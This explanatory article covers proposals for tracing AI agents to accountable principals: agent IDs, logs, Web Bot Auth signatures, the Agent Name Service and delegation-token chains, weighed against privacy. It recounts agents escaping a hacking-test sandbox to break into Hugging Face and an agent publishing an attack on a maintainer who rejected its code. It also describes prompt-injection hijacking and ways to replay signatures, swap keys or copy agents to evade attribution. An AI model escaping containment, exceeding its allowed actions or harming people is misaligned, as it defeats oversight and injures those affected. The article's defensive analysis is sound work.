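# Making AI agents traceable to governments while protecting their users' privacy

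## Why AI agents are hard to trace, and what a government would need to see

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that takes actions in outside systems with little step-by-step supervision. It can book a hotel, negotiate a price, write code or move money, and it may work for hours between human instructions. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent. A counterparty is anyone or anything the agent deals with, such as a website, a bank, a person or another agent. These roles can overlap. For example, a programmer who runs free agent software on a home computer is the principal and also does most of the provider's job.

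AI agents already account for a noticeable part of online activity. In proposals from a workshop on agent infrastructure, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite figures from the network company Cloudflare that put non-human traffic at more than half of all internet traffic and the rise in requests from AI agents at over 1,700%. Non-human traffic also includes older bots, such as search engine crawlers, so agents account for only part of it.

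A dispute over a plane ticket shows why AI agents are hard to trace. The example comes from *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants a refund, but it isn't clear who owes it. The user's own agent may have left out the word "cheap" when it passed on the request. The agency's agent may have picked the fare that pays more commission, or the airline's agent may have left the cheaper seats out of its reply.

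Each company involved probably keeps a log. The airline's log might show a valid order for a business-class seat and a successful payment. That record would be accurate, but it wouldn't help the user because nothing in it connects the order to the original request. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the same problem in payment systems, whose logs typically record the payment without clearly linking it to what the user wanted or who approved it.

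A court that hears the refund claim has to find out which agent acted, who answers for it, and what it did. It can learn one of these without learning the others. The airline may know which software placed the order but not that it was acting for a traveller. Or the court may know the names of the traveller, the agency and the airline but not whose agent changed the request. Identifying an agent is also harder than identifying a person because, as Hadfield and colleagues point out, agents can split into versions, multiply as identical copies or merge, and may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

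### One agent traced, one not

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the time the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, its staff had used a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. They did not know which AI model had driven the agents, or even whether it was a company's hosted model or one that anyone can download. They reported the break-in to law enforcement without being able to name a culprit.

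Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped from a closed environment where it was testing its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July an internal alert set off an investigation, and the next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account at an outside storage service. They then contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and its own investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

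Attribution succeeded here because records that two companies had kept separately happened to match. Agent labels and owner registers played no part. The match depended on a source that kept its own logs, searched them and contacted the victim, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden will do none of that. Hadfield and colleagues therefore expect later attacks to be harder to attribute, and note that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse.

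In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. When Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, the agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that finding out whose computer it runs on is impossible in practice. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on their own machine without registering, and no central company could switch it off.

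Shambaugh used the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, to establish that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. This pattern suggested a machine acting alone but gave no clue to its owner. After six days the operator came forward anonymously, described the project as a social experiment and denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand. Shambaugh could not verify this account. He put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the operator had directed the attack and 5% that a human had been posing as an AI.

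The operator also described switching between models from several companies so that no single company had a full record of what the agent did. A court order to any one of them would have produced at most part of that record. The agent used a consistent name, but such a name only distinguishes one account from another and doesn't identify anyone who could pay damages.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

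Much of the vocabulary for these problems comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper that appeared two years before either incident. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. The paper's "deployer" operates the system and serves it to users, and is roughly the agent provider. Its "user" gives the agent instructions and is often the principal, but an employee may type the instructions for an agent that acts on the employer's behalf.

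The first of the three proposed measures is an agent identifier, which shows that an agent is taking part in an interaction and, in more specific forms, which agent it is. It might be a watermark in an image or a line of data attached to a request. The designer has to choose which of the agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and how specific it is. The identifier can also link to an "agent card" that lists details such as the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people involved. If several people complain of a scam, a regulator could match the identifier in the transactions to a card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

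Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, so that the provider or the counterparty can flag or block them. It suits clear rules, such as a spending limit. In the flight case, a monitor might have held the business-class purchase until the user confirmed it, much as a bank suspends a card when it suspects fraud. Monitoring doesn't require keeping records, since a filter can delete an abusive message without storing a copy. This is good for privacy but leaves a court with little to examine afterwards.

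Activity logs record certain inputs and outputs of an agent. The deployer can in principle log everything that passes in or out, while the airline can log only what reaches its system. Chan and colleagues note that harm may surface long after an agent has stopped running, which is a reason to keep logs for a long time. They also note that more detailed logs are both more useful and more intrusive.

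Identifiers help to establish which agent acted and, where a card names the people behind it, who is responsible for it. Logs help to establish what it did. Chan and colleagues offered these measures as options for further study, not for immediate adoption. Their proposals rely on deployers, who can already see the inputs and outputs of the systems they run, and they recognised that a malicious user could avoid deployers by running downloadable software. A user does not have to be malicious to fall largely outside such a scheme, as the case of MJ Rathbun's operator shows.

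### Legibility, and the people behind the agents

A society is legible when its government can see and sort what goes on in it, a term the political scientist James C. Scott popularized in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In his account, the premodern state had no detailed map of its land or its people, and no common measure for what it did know. Family names, censuses and standard units of measurement were among the remedies. Scott's later essay in Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), explains that such devices serve officials. Local people can already tell one another apart by local custom, but an official is a stranger and needs names that identify one person unambiguously across many places.

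A judge in the flight case is a stranger in this sense. The booking agency may recognise the agents it deals with every day, but a court can't identify them from the agency's private labels.

Scott compared state records to simplified maps and warned that, "when allied with state power", such maps let officials remake what they show. A land register drawn up for tax records who holds what, but it also creates a system of ownership because its categories have the force of law. A register of agents could have a similar effect. If banks and airlines dealt only with agents that had a registered principal, an unregistered agent on a home computer would be useless for most purposes, and whoever ran the register would help decide who may use an agent.

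Legibility does not lead to disaster by itself. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) reads Scott as arguing that legibility gives states a capacity, and that catastrophes such as Soviet collectivisation came when planners combined excessive confidence in their own science with authoritarian power. Nor is everyone free when the state cannot see what people do. Replying to Scott in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), the economist Brad DeLong gave the example of the countryside under the emperor Justinian, where the landlord Flavius Apion's hired men beat tenants who displeased him. DeLong's point also applies to AI agents, since obscurity protected MJ Rathbun's operator and did nothing for the man under attack. But his example is a warning about governments too, because Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy.

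Privacy is the harder problem. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents stand in for humans across a wide range of activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. The log that would settle the flight dispute also contains the traveller's destination, dates and budget, and perhaps the reason for the trip. Agents may even be easier to watch than people, because so much of what they do passes through a few providers, and a government or a provider could abuse that access.

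They propose collecting data in proportion to the risk and giving each party the least access its purpose requires. Access can vary in detail, from statistics to records without names to records that identify people. It can also vary in quantity, from the whole archive to the results of an approved search to particular records that someone must give a compelling reason to see. A regulator who wants to know how often agents buy the wrong fare needs only totals, while the court needs one chain of records, with names, for one booking. It is hard to build a link from agent to principal that the court can rely on without letting officials trace everyone else at will.

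### Hashes and signatures

Most attempts at such a link rely on two cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Suppose the user's agent deposits the hash of its flight request with a neutral party on Monday. If a court receives the full text months later, it can compute the hash again and compare it with the deposited one to see whether anyone has altered the request. But hashing is a poor way to hide data that others can guess. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer can hash them all and compare the results in minutes, so replacing the phone numbers in a log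 with their hashes does little to hide them.

A public-key signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and gives out a mathematically related public key. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), usually from the hash of *m*. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* was made from *m* with the matching private key. If the user's agent signs its request for a cheap flight, the agency cannot change the wording and pass the new version off as the one the agent signed. A valid signature shows only that something with access to the private key signed exactly this message. A thief may have copied the key, a thousand copies of one agent may share it, and the message may be false.

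A public key also doesn't contain its owner's name. Shambaugh's test for anyone claiming to operate MJ Rathbun had a similar limit. He asked them to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. Passing would have shown that the person controlled the account without revealing who they were, and he was willing to let them stay anonymous. Linking a key to someone who can answer in court requires a third party to vouch for whose key it is.

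## Identifying the agent itself

"The agent that booked my flight" can mean the trained AI model that produces text and decisions, or a product that a company has built around the model, such as a travel assistant. It can also mean one running instance of that product, with its own instructions, memory and history, or a sub-agent that the instance started to handle part of the job. An identifier can refer to any of these, and the choice determines what a court could find out about the unwanted business-class ticket.

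If the booking agency recorded only the model, the court could ask whether the same model had dropped words such as "cheap" from other travellers' requests, which would suggest a defect. But thousands of products may use that model, so the court wouldn't know which company to ask for records. The product's name would identify that company. An instance identifier would identify the session in which the traveller typed the request, so the court could check whether the request included "cheap". If that session started one sub-agent to compare fares and another to pay, the court would need an identifier for each to tell which one dropped the word.

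Existing standards are often vague about the level at which they identify an agent. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion of this at the Internet Engineering Task Force's 127th meeting, about OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons. OAuth's client identifiers have not clearly separated a piece of software from one running instance of it. Flanagan adds that the information a service needs depends on its purpose, and that some services may not need to identify the agent at all.

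### An ID for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly equivalent to a single chat session. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up both the maintenance history of a particular Boeing 747 and information about all 747s.

Each ID has a unique string, called the identifier, and a set of attributes. The simplest identifier joins a code for the system to a code for the instance. If the provider puts a different model behind the product, the system code should change. The attributes are any other information that could help someone deal with the agent, such as safety documentation, an auditor's certificate, past incidents, or the IDs of agents it created or that created it. Not everyone has to see every attribute. The airline might see the certificate,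 while only the authorities could see who the user is.

The airline also has to know that the ID is genuine and belongs to the agent it is dealing with. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: someone could alter an ID on its way to the airline, forge one in a provider's name, or attach a real ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. The provider has to bind the ID to each thing the agent sends to stop an attacker from using a real ID with a different agent. Even then, the airline has to trust whoever wrote the ID, because a provider can sign an outdated or false description.

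The proposal recommends limited trials of agent IDs in areas such as large payments and contact with humans, and suggests that services slow down agents without IDs instead of refusing them.

Websites already give software a kind of identifier called an access token. After a user logs in and consents, the website issues this string of characters, and the software presents it with each request. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain that a token belongs to one service, so it cannot link what an agent does at different services or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. In the flight case, the agency might issue one token to the traveller's agent and the airline another to the agency's agent, and nothing in either token would show that they belonged to the same purchase. If the traveller's agent malfunctioned and flooded ten websites with orders, each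 site could cancel its own token without learning about the other nine. Internet addresses can't reliably make these links either, because they change and several users can share one.

### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing the requests that automated software sends to websites. Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025, and an Internet Engineering Task Force working group adopted it as a draft in September 2026, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). It was already in use by then. Until now, websites have mostly identified such software by its "user agent", a line of text in which it names itself, and by lists of internet addresses. But anyone can copy a user agent, and cloud companies lease the same addresses to one customer after another.

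In the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the agent provider first generates a key pair. It keeps the private key and puts the public key in a directory, a small file usually at a fixed location on the provider's own website.

When the traveller's agent asks the booking agency's site for fares, it adds three lines to the request. One gives the address of the directory. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with the time of signing, the expiry time, a hash of the public key and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth. The last holds the signature itself. In a minimal request, the signed message is

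*m* = (the agency's domain, the directory's address, time of signing, expiry time, hash of the public key, tag)

and the signature is *s* = Sign(private key, *m*).

The agency's server, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, then checks the request. It fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the public key whose hash matches. It checks that the signature hasn't expired and runs Verify(public key, *m*, *s*). If these checks pass, the server can attribute the request to the directory's address. Because the address is the identifier, sites still recognize the provider after it replaces its keys. The provider publishes the new key beside the old one and removes the old one later.

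The server has to record which address each key came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key in his own directory, wait for the server to store it, and then sign a request that names a competitor's directory. The server would verify the signature with the stored key and attribute the request to the competitor, who would have no way of noticing.

A copied signature remains usable until it expires. The draft requires the signature to cover the site's domain, but not the page, the type of request or the contents. Someone who got hold of the signed lines from a fare search, perhaps from a leaked log, could attach them to an order for a business-class seat on the same site. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. A site can reject a copy sooner if the signature includes a nonce, a random value that the signer uses only once, and the site keeps a record of the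 nonces it has seen. The draft allows nonces but doesn't require them. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests an expiry time of about a minute because it doesn't check for repeated nonces.

Narrow coverage also weakens the signature as evidence. If the signature doesn't cover the contents of the order, the agency could later change "economy" to "business" in its own records and the signature would still verify. To prevent this, the agent has to add a hash of the contents and sign that too. The draft leaves this optional, since most automated requests only fetch pages. A court also needs the public key that was in use on the day of the order. Providers are supposed to delete expired keys from their directories, so the agency would need to have saved a copy.

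A stolen key is hard to cancel. The provider can delete it from the directory, but each website keeps accepting it until the website's stored copy of the directory expires. The draft's sample directory allows copies to be stored for a day.

### Domain names, certificates and short-lived credentials

The Agent Name Service, or ANS, is designed for agents that offer services to other agents, such as the airline's booking agent. An agent's name consists of a version number and a domain name, for example version 1.0.0 at a particular address on the airline's domain. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a registration authority first checks that the applicant controls the domain by asking the applicant to place a value the authority has chosen in the domain's public records or on its website. The agent then needs two certificates, which are signed statements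 that tie a key to a name. One is the type ordinary websites use and covers the domain, while the other covers the full name, including the version. Finally, the authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public list built to expose any later change.

Every change to the agent's code or configuration requires a new version number and a new registration. A court could therefore learn from the log that the airline had declared version 3.2 of its agent on the day of the sale and replaced it a week later. A Web Bot Auth directory offers less, because a provider can rewrite its software completely without changing the directory. But the log records only what the airline declared. Courtney and colleagues leave to future work the problem of proving that the agent is running the declared code, so an operator who changes the software without registering the change keeps a valid certificate.

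They open with the example of a company's payment agent that must wire $50,000 to a supplier's agent and faces an impostor with a similar domain name. ANS only partly solves this. For basic registration, an applicant must show that it controls a domain but not which organisation it belongs to, so the impostor could register the lookalike domain and receive genuine certificates for it. The log would show how recently the name had appeared. An applicant can add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for companies, but doesn't have to.

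In November 2026, with the support of eleven organisations, the Agent Name Service (ANS) became a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. Its specifications are still drafts. According to its home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, each application decides what an identified agent may do.

Neither system normally identifies individual instances of an agent. A thousand simultaneous copies of the airline's agent would share one ANS name, and a thousand travellers' agents can share one Web Bot Auth directory. Large companies face a similar problem in their own data centres, where running programs, which engineers call workloads, constantly start and stop and have to recognise one another. Instead of a password that lasts for months, the platform that starts a workload can give it a credential that expires within minutes or hours, so a thief who copies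 it has little time to use it. The platform issues the credential because it has a record of what it started and where, and it can renew the credential automatically while the program runs.

Such credentials suit a sub-agent that exists for a few seconds, and they can be as specific as the platform chooses. They work less well between organizations that don't know each other. The airline has to trust the platform that issued the credential, and once the credential has expired, the platform's logs may be the only way to find out which session it belonged to. The Internet Engineering Task Force has a working group on workload identity across systems. Flanagan describes a discussion from that group's joint session with the OAuth group.

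### What a valid signature proves

A valid Web Bot Auth signature proves that a holder of a particular private key signed the covered parts of a request, and that the directory at the stated address listed the matching public key when the site fetched it. An ANS certificate shows that whoever registered the agent controlled the domain at the time and declared a particular version.

Meunier and Major state that a signature reveals nothing about whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent that has read a web page with hidden instructions from an attacker, a trick known as prompt injection, will sign its requests exactly as it did before.

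It also does not identify the user. Their protocol does not authenticate people, and they advise against tying a key to one person because websites could use it for tracking. Rijo reports that Amazon's service for running agents signs web traffic with its own key, and that keys for individual customers are only planned. A website that receives one of these requests can complain to Amazon, which would then have to identify the responsible customer from its own records.

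The signature also doesn't show which model ran. MJ Rathbun's operator, who kept switching models, could have signed every request with the same key. The kind of ID proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* would name the system, but a website would still have to trust that the provider had named the right one.

### Copies, branches and mergers

Tail numbers work because aircraft can't be copied quickly, but agents can. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that if someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same identifier. If they also share a private key, a court can't tell from a signature which copy ordered a ticket.

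Giving every copy a new identifier would remove this ambiguity, but the owner of an agent with a long list of complaints could then copy it, delete the original and carry on under an identifier with no complaints. Web Bot Auth has the same weakness, since an operator can abandon one directory and set up another.

It is unclear what should count as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, notes that AI systems from different companies can work together and that an agent may persist after all its original parts have been replaced. It proposes counting agents by looking for coherent sets of beliefs and desires. Observers would have to infer these from behaviour, which a website could hardly do before selling a ticket.

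A more practical approach is to record descent, meaning which agent came from which. Two of the proposals give rules for common cases.

| What happens | What happens to the identifier | Proposed in |
|---|---|---|
| A user reloads a saved session | It stays the same, because past incidents are still relevant | Chan and colleagues |
| A session splits into two branches | Each branch gets a new one, linked to the original | Chan and colleagues |
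| Several instances combine into one | The combination gets a new one, linked to its parts, which may go on running | Chan and colleagues |
| A user trains the model further on new data | The system code changes and links to the old one | Chan and colleagues |
| An agent moves to another server | It stays the same if the move was authorised and a check confirms continuity | *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* |
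| A copy starts up under separate control | The copy gets a new identity and its own private memory | *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* |

Applying these rules requires a record whenever one agent gives rise to another. The record would need at least the identifiers of parent and child, the time, and what the child inherited, such as memory, instructions and access to tools. It would also need a signature from someone entitled to make the change, or a thief could register a stolen copy as the rightful successor. Since agents can merge, a child may have several parents. A court would use these links to trace the sub-agent that paid for a ticket back to the session in which the traveller asked for it, and a provider that had to stop a faulty agent would use them to find every copy still running.

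*IDs for AI Systems* gives the example of a user whose agent creates sub-agents, possibly with several providers, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company that carries the calls stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might reach the same person by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The user could also choose providers that don't issue IDs, although the telephone company could then refuse agents without them.

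A provider can automatically record which agent a copy came from when it makes the copy itself, but users can easily create copies without leaving such a record. Someone who pastes an old conversation into a new session has in effect copied the agent, but the provider sees only a new customer request. Someone who runs a program at home that combines the answers of two hosted agents has created a third agent that neither provider can see. A provider could compare its users' sessions for suspicious similarities, but this would mean reading a lot of private text, and Chan and colleagues would consider it only where the stakes are high. Often, no record currently exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that agents can create further agents without registering them or recording the authority under which they act, and that sub-agents often disappear after finishing their task.

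One legal proposal largely avoids the need to count agents. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes the "A-corp", a registered legal entity through which any collection of AI systems would hold money and computing power. Agents need these resources to act, and a court could seize them without deciding how many agents there were. An A-corp might pay for the refund, though it wouldn't help the court identify which copy dropped the word "cheap".

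### How identifiers help attackers

Criminals could exploit the same identifiers that help courts. Chan and colleagues warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that if records of an agent's activity leak, attackers could use them to pick out the most valuable targets. An agent that regularly moves large sums would stand out. The records would also show which websites it visits most, so an attacker could plant hidden instructions on those pages to hijack it when it returns. The hijacked agent might then hand over its user's data or transfer money. Attackers could also steal an agent's ID and act under the victim's name.

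Ordinary businesses might use identifiers in a similar but milder way. *IDs for AI Systems* compares identifiers to cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people across websites, and suggests that companies or political campaigns could try to influence particular agents as a way to reach those agents' users. Flanagan gives the example of an agent looking for a flight that accommodates its user's medical condition, stays under a price limit and gets the user to a job interview without their current employer finding out. Someone who could connect that agent's dealings with different services would learn much more than the fact that somebody had looked at airline websites.

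The privacy risk depends on how many people share an identifier. If a large provider signs for a million users with one directory, the signature alone doesn't let a website single out any of them. An instance identifier singles out one session, and links to its ancestors can connect that session to all the others. People who run their own agents may be the most exposed, even under Web Bot Auth. Its draft advises against long-lived unique identifiers for keys, but a directory's address is supposed to stay the same when the keys change. If only one person's agent uses that address, every website the agent visits can recognise it.

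## Showing who authorised the agent

A signature can show whose key signed a request, but the booking agency also needs to know whether a traveller allowed the purchase. In delegation, a principal gives limited authority to an agent, or one agent gives it to another. A delegation chain records this in a series of signed statements. For example, the traveller signs a statement that an agent may buy one ticket for up to €300, and that agent signs another that passes part of this authority to a second agent. Anyone who trusts the traveller's key can follow the signatures from the order back to the traveller.

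The simplest alternative is to type a card number and a budget into the agent's instructions. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that the budget then holds only if the agent behaves reliably and nobody tricks it. They propose that the booking service instead store the card and enforce a spending limit the user sets.

### Three tokens

Their design builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth lets a user give one service limited access to their account at another. For example, a calendar app can read an itinerary from an airline without the user's airline password. OpenID Connect adds a statement of who the user is, signed by an identity provider such as Google.

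The traveller first logs in to the identity provider, which issues a user token. The traveller then registers the agent there, or the agent's vendor does so in the background. This creates an agent token with the agent's identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits. Finally, the traveller signs a delegation token that binds the other two:

*m* = (hash of user token, hash of agent token, permissions, expiry time)

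*s* = Sign(traveller's private key, *m*)

The hashes stop anyone from attaching the permission to a different user or agent. The token can also include the purpose of the task and an address where services can check whether the traveller has withdrawn permission. The agency verifies the signatures, compares the hashes and checks the order against the permissions. It then knows that it is dealing with an AI agent, who that agent acts for and what that person allowed.

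The result is only as reliable in court as the identity provider's checks. South and colleagues would accept a link to an email account, which an operator like MJ Rathbun's could open under a false name. Few travellers have their own signing keys. If the agent provider kept the keys for its users, a signature would show that the provider's software had signed, and the court would need the provider's records to establish that the traveller had agreed.

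### Authority should only narrow

Suppose the traveller's main agent finds a fare and starts a payment agent to buy the ticket. The payment agent needs less authority than the main agent, and for less time.

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The traveller | The main agent |
| On behalf of | The traveller | The traveller |
| Given to | The main agent | The payment agent |
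| Permitted actions | Search for flights, buy one ticket | Buy one ticket |
| Cabin | Economy | Economy |
| Spending limit | €300 | €240 |
| Expires at | 18:00 | 14:10 |
| Link to earlier token | None | Hash of the first token |

Let *A* be the set of permitted actions, *C* the permitted cabins, *L* the spending limit and *E* the expiry time. The second token is acceptable only if

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁, *C*₂ ⊆ *C*₁, *L*₂ ≤ *L*₁ and *E*₂ ≤ *E*₁,

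where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. These rules follow Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). If the second token leaves out the spending limit, the agency must reject it, because no limit is wider than €300. It must also refuse the order if it doesn't recognise a type of limit. The hash prevents the payment agent from presenting its token alongside a more generous one that the traveller signed for another purpose.

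The agency can do all this without contacting whoever issued the first token, as long as it has a public key it trusts for that token. But Asor's draft doesn't specify which key must sign later tokens. Unless the agency requires the second token to be signed with the main agent's key, anyone who has seen the first token could write a second one and name themselves as the recipient.

The rules also don't limit the total that agents can spend. The main agent could start two payment agents with a limit of €240 each. Both tokens would pass, so together the agents could spend €480. Asor leaves it to the system that issues the tokens to limit how many an agent can hand out.

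*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out the established method, which works differently. The main agent sends its token to an authorization server, which issues tokens, and gets back a new one for the payment agent. The new token can name the traveller, the payment agent as the current actor and the main agent as an earlier one. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the token names only the traveller. The service then can't tell that software is acting, and a court would learn much less from the token.

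Even when the agents are named, a service deciding whether to allow an action must ignore the earlier ones, because the standard treats them as information only. The service has to trust that the server has narrowed the authority. This is reasonable inside one company, where every service relies on the same server.

### When the next agent belongs to someone else

In the flight example, the next agent belongs to the booking agency, which has no reason to trust the server that issued the traveller's tokens. The agency may never have heard of the company that runs that server.

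*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) deals with organisations that have already agreed to trust each other. The traveller's agent asks its own authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the agency's server. The agency's server verifies the grant with a public key it already trusts, works out which user it refers to and issues its own access token. In August 2026 the draft was in the IETF's publication queue, on its way to becoming a standard. The method suits a company and its regular suppliers, but not an agent that has just found the agency through a web search.

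Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, distinguishes getting a key from knowing whose it is. The agency can download an unknown provider's public key from the provider's website, much as it does in Web Bot Auth, but it can't tell from the download which real organisation controls the key. Reece concludes that no mechanism can remove this uncertainty at first contact, but that the agency only has to accept it once, because the provider can use each old key to vouch for the next.

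Reece also wants the agency to decide without contacting the traveller's provider during the purchase. Such a call would delay the purchase, fail whenever the provider was offline, and reveal to the provider where and when its agent was being used. According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism lets the agency decide without that call while also supporting narrowing, cancellation and records that several organisations can join together. Asor's chain supports narrowing but still needs a first key that the agency trusts.

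There are plenty of proposals. At an OAuth meeting on 1 June, a participant reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, seven of them on how delegation itself should work, and called the amount overwhelming (IETF, 2026).

### Tying an agent to a registered firm

An existing register of companies could help with first contact. Each firm in it has a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), the code that applicants can add to an ANS registration. More than 100 jurisdictions use LEIs in regulatory reporting, according to *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026). Kech heads the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs the system and so has an interest in its wider use. The code is public, so anyone can copy it into a message. A verifiable LEI (vLEI) adds signed credentials that let a counterparty check whether the holder of a key represents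 the firm, and in what role.

GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes to extend these credentials to agents. In its example, a company's chief financial officer holds a credential that names her and her role. She issues an agent that moves money between currencies an "Agent Mandate Credential", which sets a transaction limit and a period of validity. The agent can then order a payment without the company's bank password, by sending the order with the whole chain of credentials, from the company to the officer to the agent. The payment company verifies each credential, confirms that nobody has cancelled the mandate, checks the amount and makes the payment.

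This would help the company in the earlier example that had to wire $50,000 to the right supplier. An impostor could register its own company but couldn't obtain a credential for the supplier's LEI.

The mandate credential is still a proposal. GLEIF hasn't yet defined its format or decided whether an agent that holds one may delegate to another agent, as agents do throughout the flight case. Payment companies would also need a standard way to receive and check the chain. Kech offers a related example, a hackathon prototype that lets customers verify that a chat or voice agent represents a particular company.

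A credential also can't contain everything that matters at the time of payment. The officer's limit stays the same, but the amount already spent changes, and a government may have imposed sanctions on the recipient that morning, so some organisation has to check these things each time. GLEIF considers the company's bank, the payment network, a specialist firm and others, but doesn't choose one. The organisation that does the checks could also keep the running total that prevents two payment agents from spending €480 between them. An LEI identifies only organisations, so it doesn't help the agency find out who a private traveller is.

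### Cancelling a delegation

At 14:00 the traveller decides not to go. Under OAuth token exchange, cancelling the main agent's token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that other agents obtained with it. Some systems pass the cancellation on, but the standard doesn't require it.

Asor relies mainly on tokens expiring early and recommends that those used to carry out an action last only seconds to minutes. For longer delegations, the issuer can publish a status list that marks cancelled tokens. The agency downloads the list from time to time and checks tokens against its own copy. If a token has been cancelled, the agency can also treat every token further down the chain as cancelled.

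The price of checking locally is a delay. If the agency downloaded the list at 13:55 and does so every half hour, it won't learn of the cancellation until 14:25. The payment agent's token expires at 14:10, however, so the traveller is at risk for ten minutes. In general, the agency may accept a cancelled token until

min(expiry time, time of the next download).

Reece would have the agency refuse orders when its list is older than a set limit, so an agency that can't reach the list loses sales.

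The original token stays valid after the main agent hands over a narrower one, so the main agent can still spend €300 after authorising the payment agent to spend €240. Cancelling a token also doesn't undo the purchase of a ticket that the agent has already bought.

### From "cheap" to a rule

A computer can check whether a seat is in economy and whether a fare is at most €300, but it can't check whether the fare is "cheap" until someone sets a maximum price.

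South and colleagues find formal permission rules precise but often long, and awkward for open-ended tasks. They consider plain language easier for users, but think a language model's reading of it is too unreliable to be the only safeguard. They propose having a model translate the user's request into formal rules, which the user then corrects and approves.

The traveller's request might become "economy, at most €300". But if fares were high that day, the model might set the limit at €900, and the traveller might approve this without reading it. South and colleagues warn that people who see too many permission requests stop reviewing them properly. An attacker could also use hidden instructions to make the model write looser rules. If the traveller doesn't mention refunds, there may be no rule about them, and a non-cancellable ticket would then pass every check.

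The problem recurs whenever one agent passes a request to another in ordinary language. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent reply with its reading of the permissions in structured form, for the user or the first agent to approve. In the flight case, if the agency's agent had replied "any cabin, no price limit", someone could have noticed before the purchase that "cheap" was missing.

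For expensive or dangerous actions, Reece would also require a person's approval at the moment of the action. Each approval would cover one exact order, such as a non-cancellable business-class seat at €850, and could be used only once. Agents along the chain could add an approval requirement but not remove one. The approval would prove only which order it was for, since the person may have overlooked the word "non-cancellable".

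### Does the chain settle who is responsible?

Suppose the traveller's token allowed one economy ticket for up to €300, and the airline sold a business-class seat for €850. The chain would be strong evidence for the traveller, since it would show that the order exceeded these limits and that a proper check would have stopped it.

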